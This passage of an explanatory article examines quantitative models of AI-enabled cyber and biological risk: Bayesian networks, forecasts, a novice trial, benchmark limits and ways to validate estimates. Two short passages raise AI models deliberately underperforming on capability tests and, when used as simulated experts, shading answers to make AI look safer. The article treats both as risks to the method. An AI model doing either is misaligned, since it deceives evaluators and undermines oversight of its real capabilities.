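Jackson and colleagues work through the example of phishing, but only as far as identifying possible nodes and evidence. Some of the evidence they cite is good. In a 2024 experiment, 54 per cent of recipients clicked when AI had automated the whole process, about as many as for messages written by human experts and far more than the 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. In a 2022 model by Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, AI matched human experts, at a click rate of 30 per cent, only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. The two figures come from different settings, but the comparison suggests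 that expert-based models can also underestimate AI.

Other nodes in the network are harder to estimate. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as five years earlier. The network requires an estimate of how much of that increase is due to AI, which can't be worked out from the total.

Larger networks also need a lot of judgements. A node that depends on five others with four states each needs a separate set of probabilities for every combination, and there are

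4⁵ = 1,024 of them.

A standard Bayesian network has no loops either, so attackers who adapt to safeguards complicate this method too. The network can show better attacks leading to better filters, but to show those filters then changing the attacks, the analyst has to add a later copy of each node.

The network also leaves people to decide what counts as an intolerable risk and, in the example, whether a 28 per cent chance of one should stop a release. Jackson and colleagues accept that this is a question for society. Their sample threshold refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threat landscape, so it has some of the vagueness they criticise in company thresholds.

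### A forecast and a trial on biological risk

Estimates for biological attacks depend even more on judgement than those for ransomware, because there have been so few attacks. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting other events. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. At constant rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would rise from about 3 per cent to 14 per cent.

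Most of the specialists expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but tests for the same study found that a model already had. The part of their forecast that could be checked quickly was therefore wrong by years. This error doesn't show that 1.5 per cent is too low, since people can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about its effects. Their median estimate fell back to about 0.4 per cent when they assumed safeguards on models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

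A written test may be a poor measure of whether AI helps a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, in which one group could use AI models and the internet and the other only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only group, and the difference was not significant.

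These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.6. But if a project had three stages and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

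The trial is a reason to doubt that high scores on biology tests translate directly into practical help for beginners. It can't confirm or refute the survey's fivefold increase, which also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and on what AI does for people with more training. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable.

Trials like this can still replace some of the guesses in a risk model. Murray and colleagues describe how Luca Righetti took a hypothetical trial result, such as a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of science students able to complete a dangerous task, and estimated how much more likely an epidemic would become. A trial can measure that rise, but the number of would-be attackers remains a judgement.

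### When the tests run out

A benchmark cannot distinguish between models that solve all its tasks. The cyber study's scale ends at that point, so every more capable model would get the same estimate. The October 2025 setting assumed an AI that could solve about 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. Less than a year later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had met the company's highest cyber threshold, so the setting no longer describes the best AI available to an attacker.

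Developers can switch to harder tests, but experts must then redo all their estimates. Even a benchmark on which models can still improve may measure the wrong thing. Neither of the study's two benchmarks tests whether a model can deceive people, which matters for phishing. Jackson and colleagues summarise a 2026 workshop of 22 experts, where participants wanted tests designed for specific risk scenarios and welcomed more open-ended exercises, such as the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses.

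### Forty-five pairs

As in ISO's coal-mine example, multiplying can mislead if the estimates depend on each other. A model with ten parameters has

10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs

that might be related. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models simply assume independence, although an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others too.

Take the attack with six stages again, and suppose nobody knows how good the AI is at hacking. There is an even chance that every stage works 90 per cent of the time or that every stage works 50 per cent of the time. The average for each stage is 70 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives a 12 per cent chance of success. The correct figure is

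(0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶) / 2 ≈ 0.27, or 27 per cent.

The cyber study accounts for some of the dependence between risk factors. Each estimate assumes that the previous stage succeeded and that the AI has a particular level of ability. The simulation also takes all its values from one expert at a time, which keeps a pessimistic expert's estimates together. But the study doesn't link the number of gangs to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more gangs.

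An error shared by several estimates can matter more than any of these links. If developers' tests underestimate what a model can do, perhaps because the testers didn't try hard enough or the model deliberately performed badly, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if they added it to their risk models. Modelling every dependency is impractical because each one needs another estimate that may be just as uncertain.

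### Checking the estimates

No one has compared these models' estimates with later outcomes well enough to show whether they are accurate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that a probability can come from the record of similar events, a well-tested theory or someone's judgement. They found no suitable record or theory for human extinction caused by AI, and regarded the remaining estimates as guesses expressed in numbers.

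They also doubted that a good forecasting record on ordinary questions carries over to very rare events, because there is no practical way to score forecasts of such events. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance each year and another gives it 0.01 per cent. The first would put the chance of ten years without a catastrophe at about 90 per cent, and the second at 99.9 per cent. Ten such years would therefore barely favour the second forecaster, even though the two annual estimates differ by a factor of 100.

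This objection applies strongly to the 1.5 per cent estimate for a human-caused epidemic but much less to ransomware, because gangs attack companies often enough that records would reveal a wrong estimate. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to refute than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures stay flat, that counts against the model, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute.

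One of Murray and colleagues' ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per gang will rise enough for security companies to notice. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported more persistent attacks, but this is weak evidence for the prediction because AI and attack methods were both changing quickly, and nobody has matched the increase to a particular level of AI ability. A better test would be to publish a prediction before a trial that compares people with and without AI, as Murray and colleagues hope to do.

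Workshop participants also suggested checks that don't require a known outcome. An analyst can vary each input and see whether the conclusion changes, or build several models on different assumptions and compare them. Two models may produce different estimates of the yearly damage but the same ranking of two safeguards by how much they reduce it. A defender could act on that ranking, though models built by people who have read the same papers may contain the same mistakes.

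### What the workshop left open

The 22 experts did not settle who should make the estimates. People who understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack are rare and expensive. Superforecasters are easier to find, and some participants thought superforecasters could match specialists on certain questions, but it is unclear whether they could do so on something as technical as one stage of a cyberattack.

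Simulated experts were more controversial. They could make thousands of estimates at little cost, and the close match on probabilities in the ransomware study is encouraging. But the study covers only one scenario, and the match on quantities was poor. Jackson and colleagues also point to a circularity, since the estimator may be much the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and give answers that make AI look safer. Tests on questions with known answers would help, though a model could answer those honestly and still mislead on the rest.

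Participants also disagreed about how detailed the models should be. A large network can represent more of what happens in an attack, but with poor data its extra precision may be false. Some favoured simpler models that aim only for the right order of magnitude. Participants generally agreed that a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack should trigger an update, but not on how often models need updating. If AI changes faster than the experts can finish their estimates, a detailed model may be out of date by the time it appears.

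How much a risk model's limitations matter depends on its purpose. Participants noted that most current risk models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so their totals are best read as minimums. Minimums are good enough for choosing between two safeguards against the same attack, but not for showing that an AI model's risk is below the maximum acceptable level.
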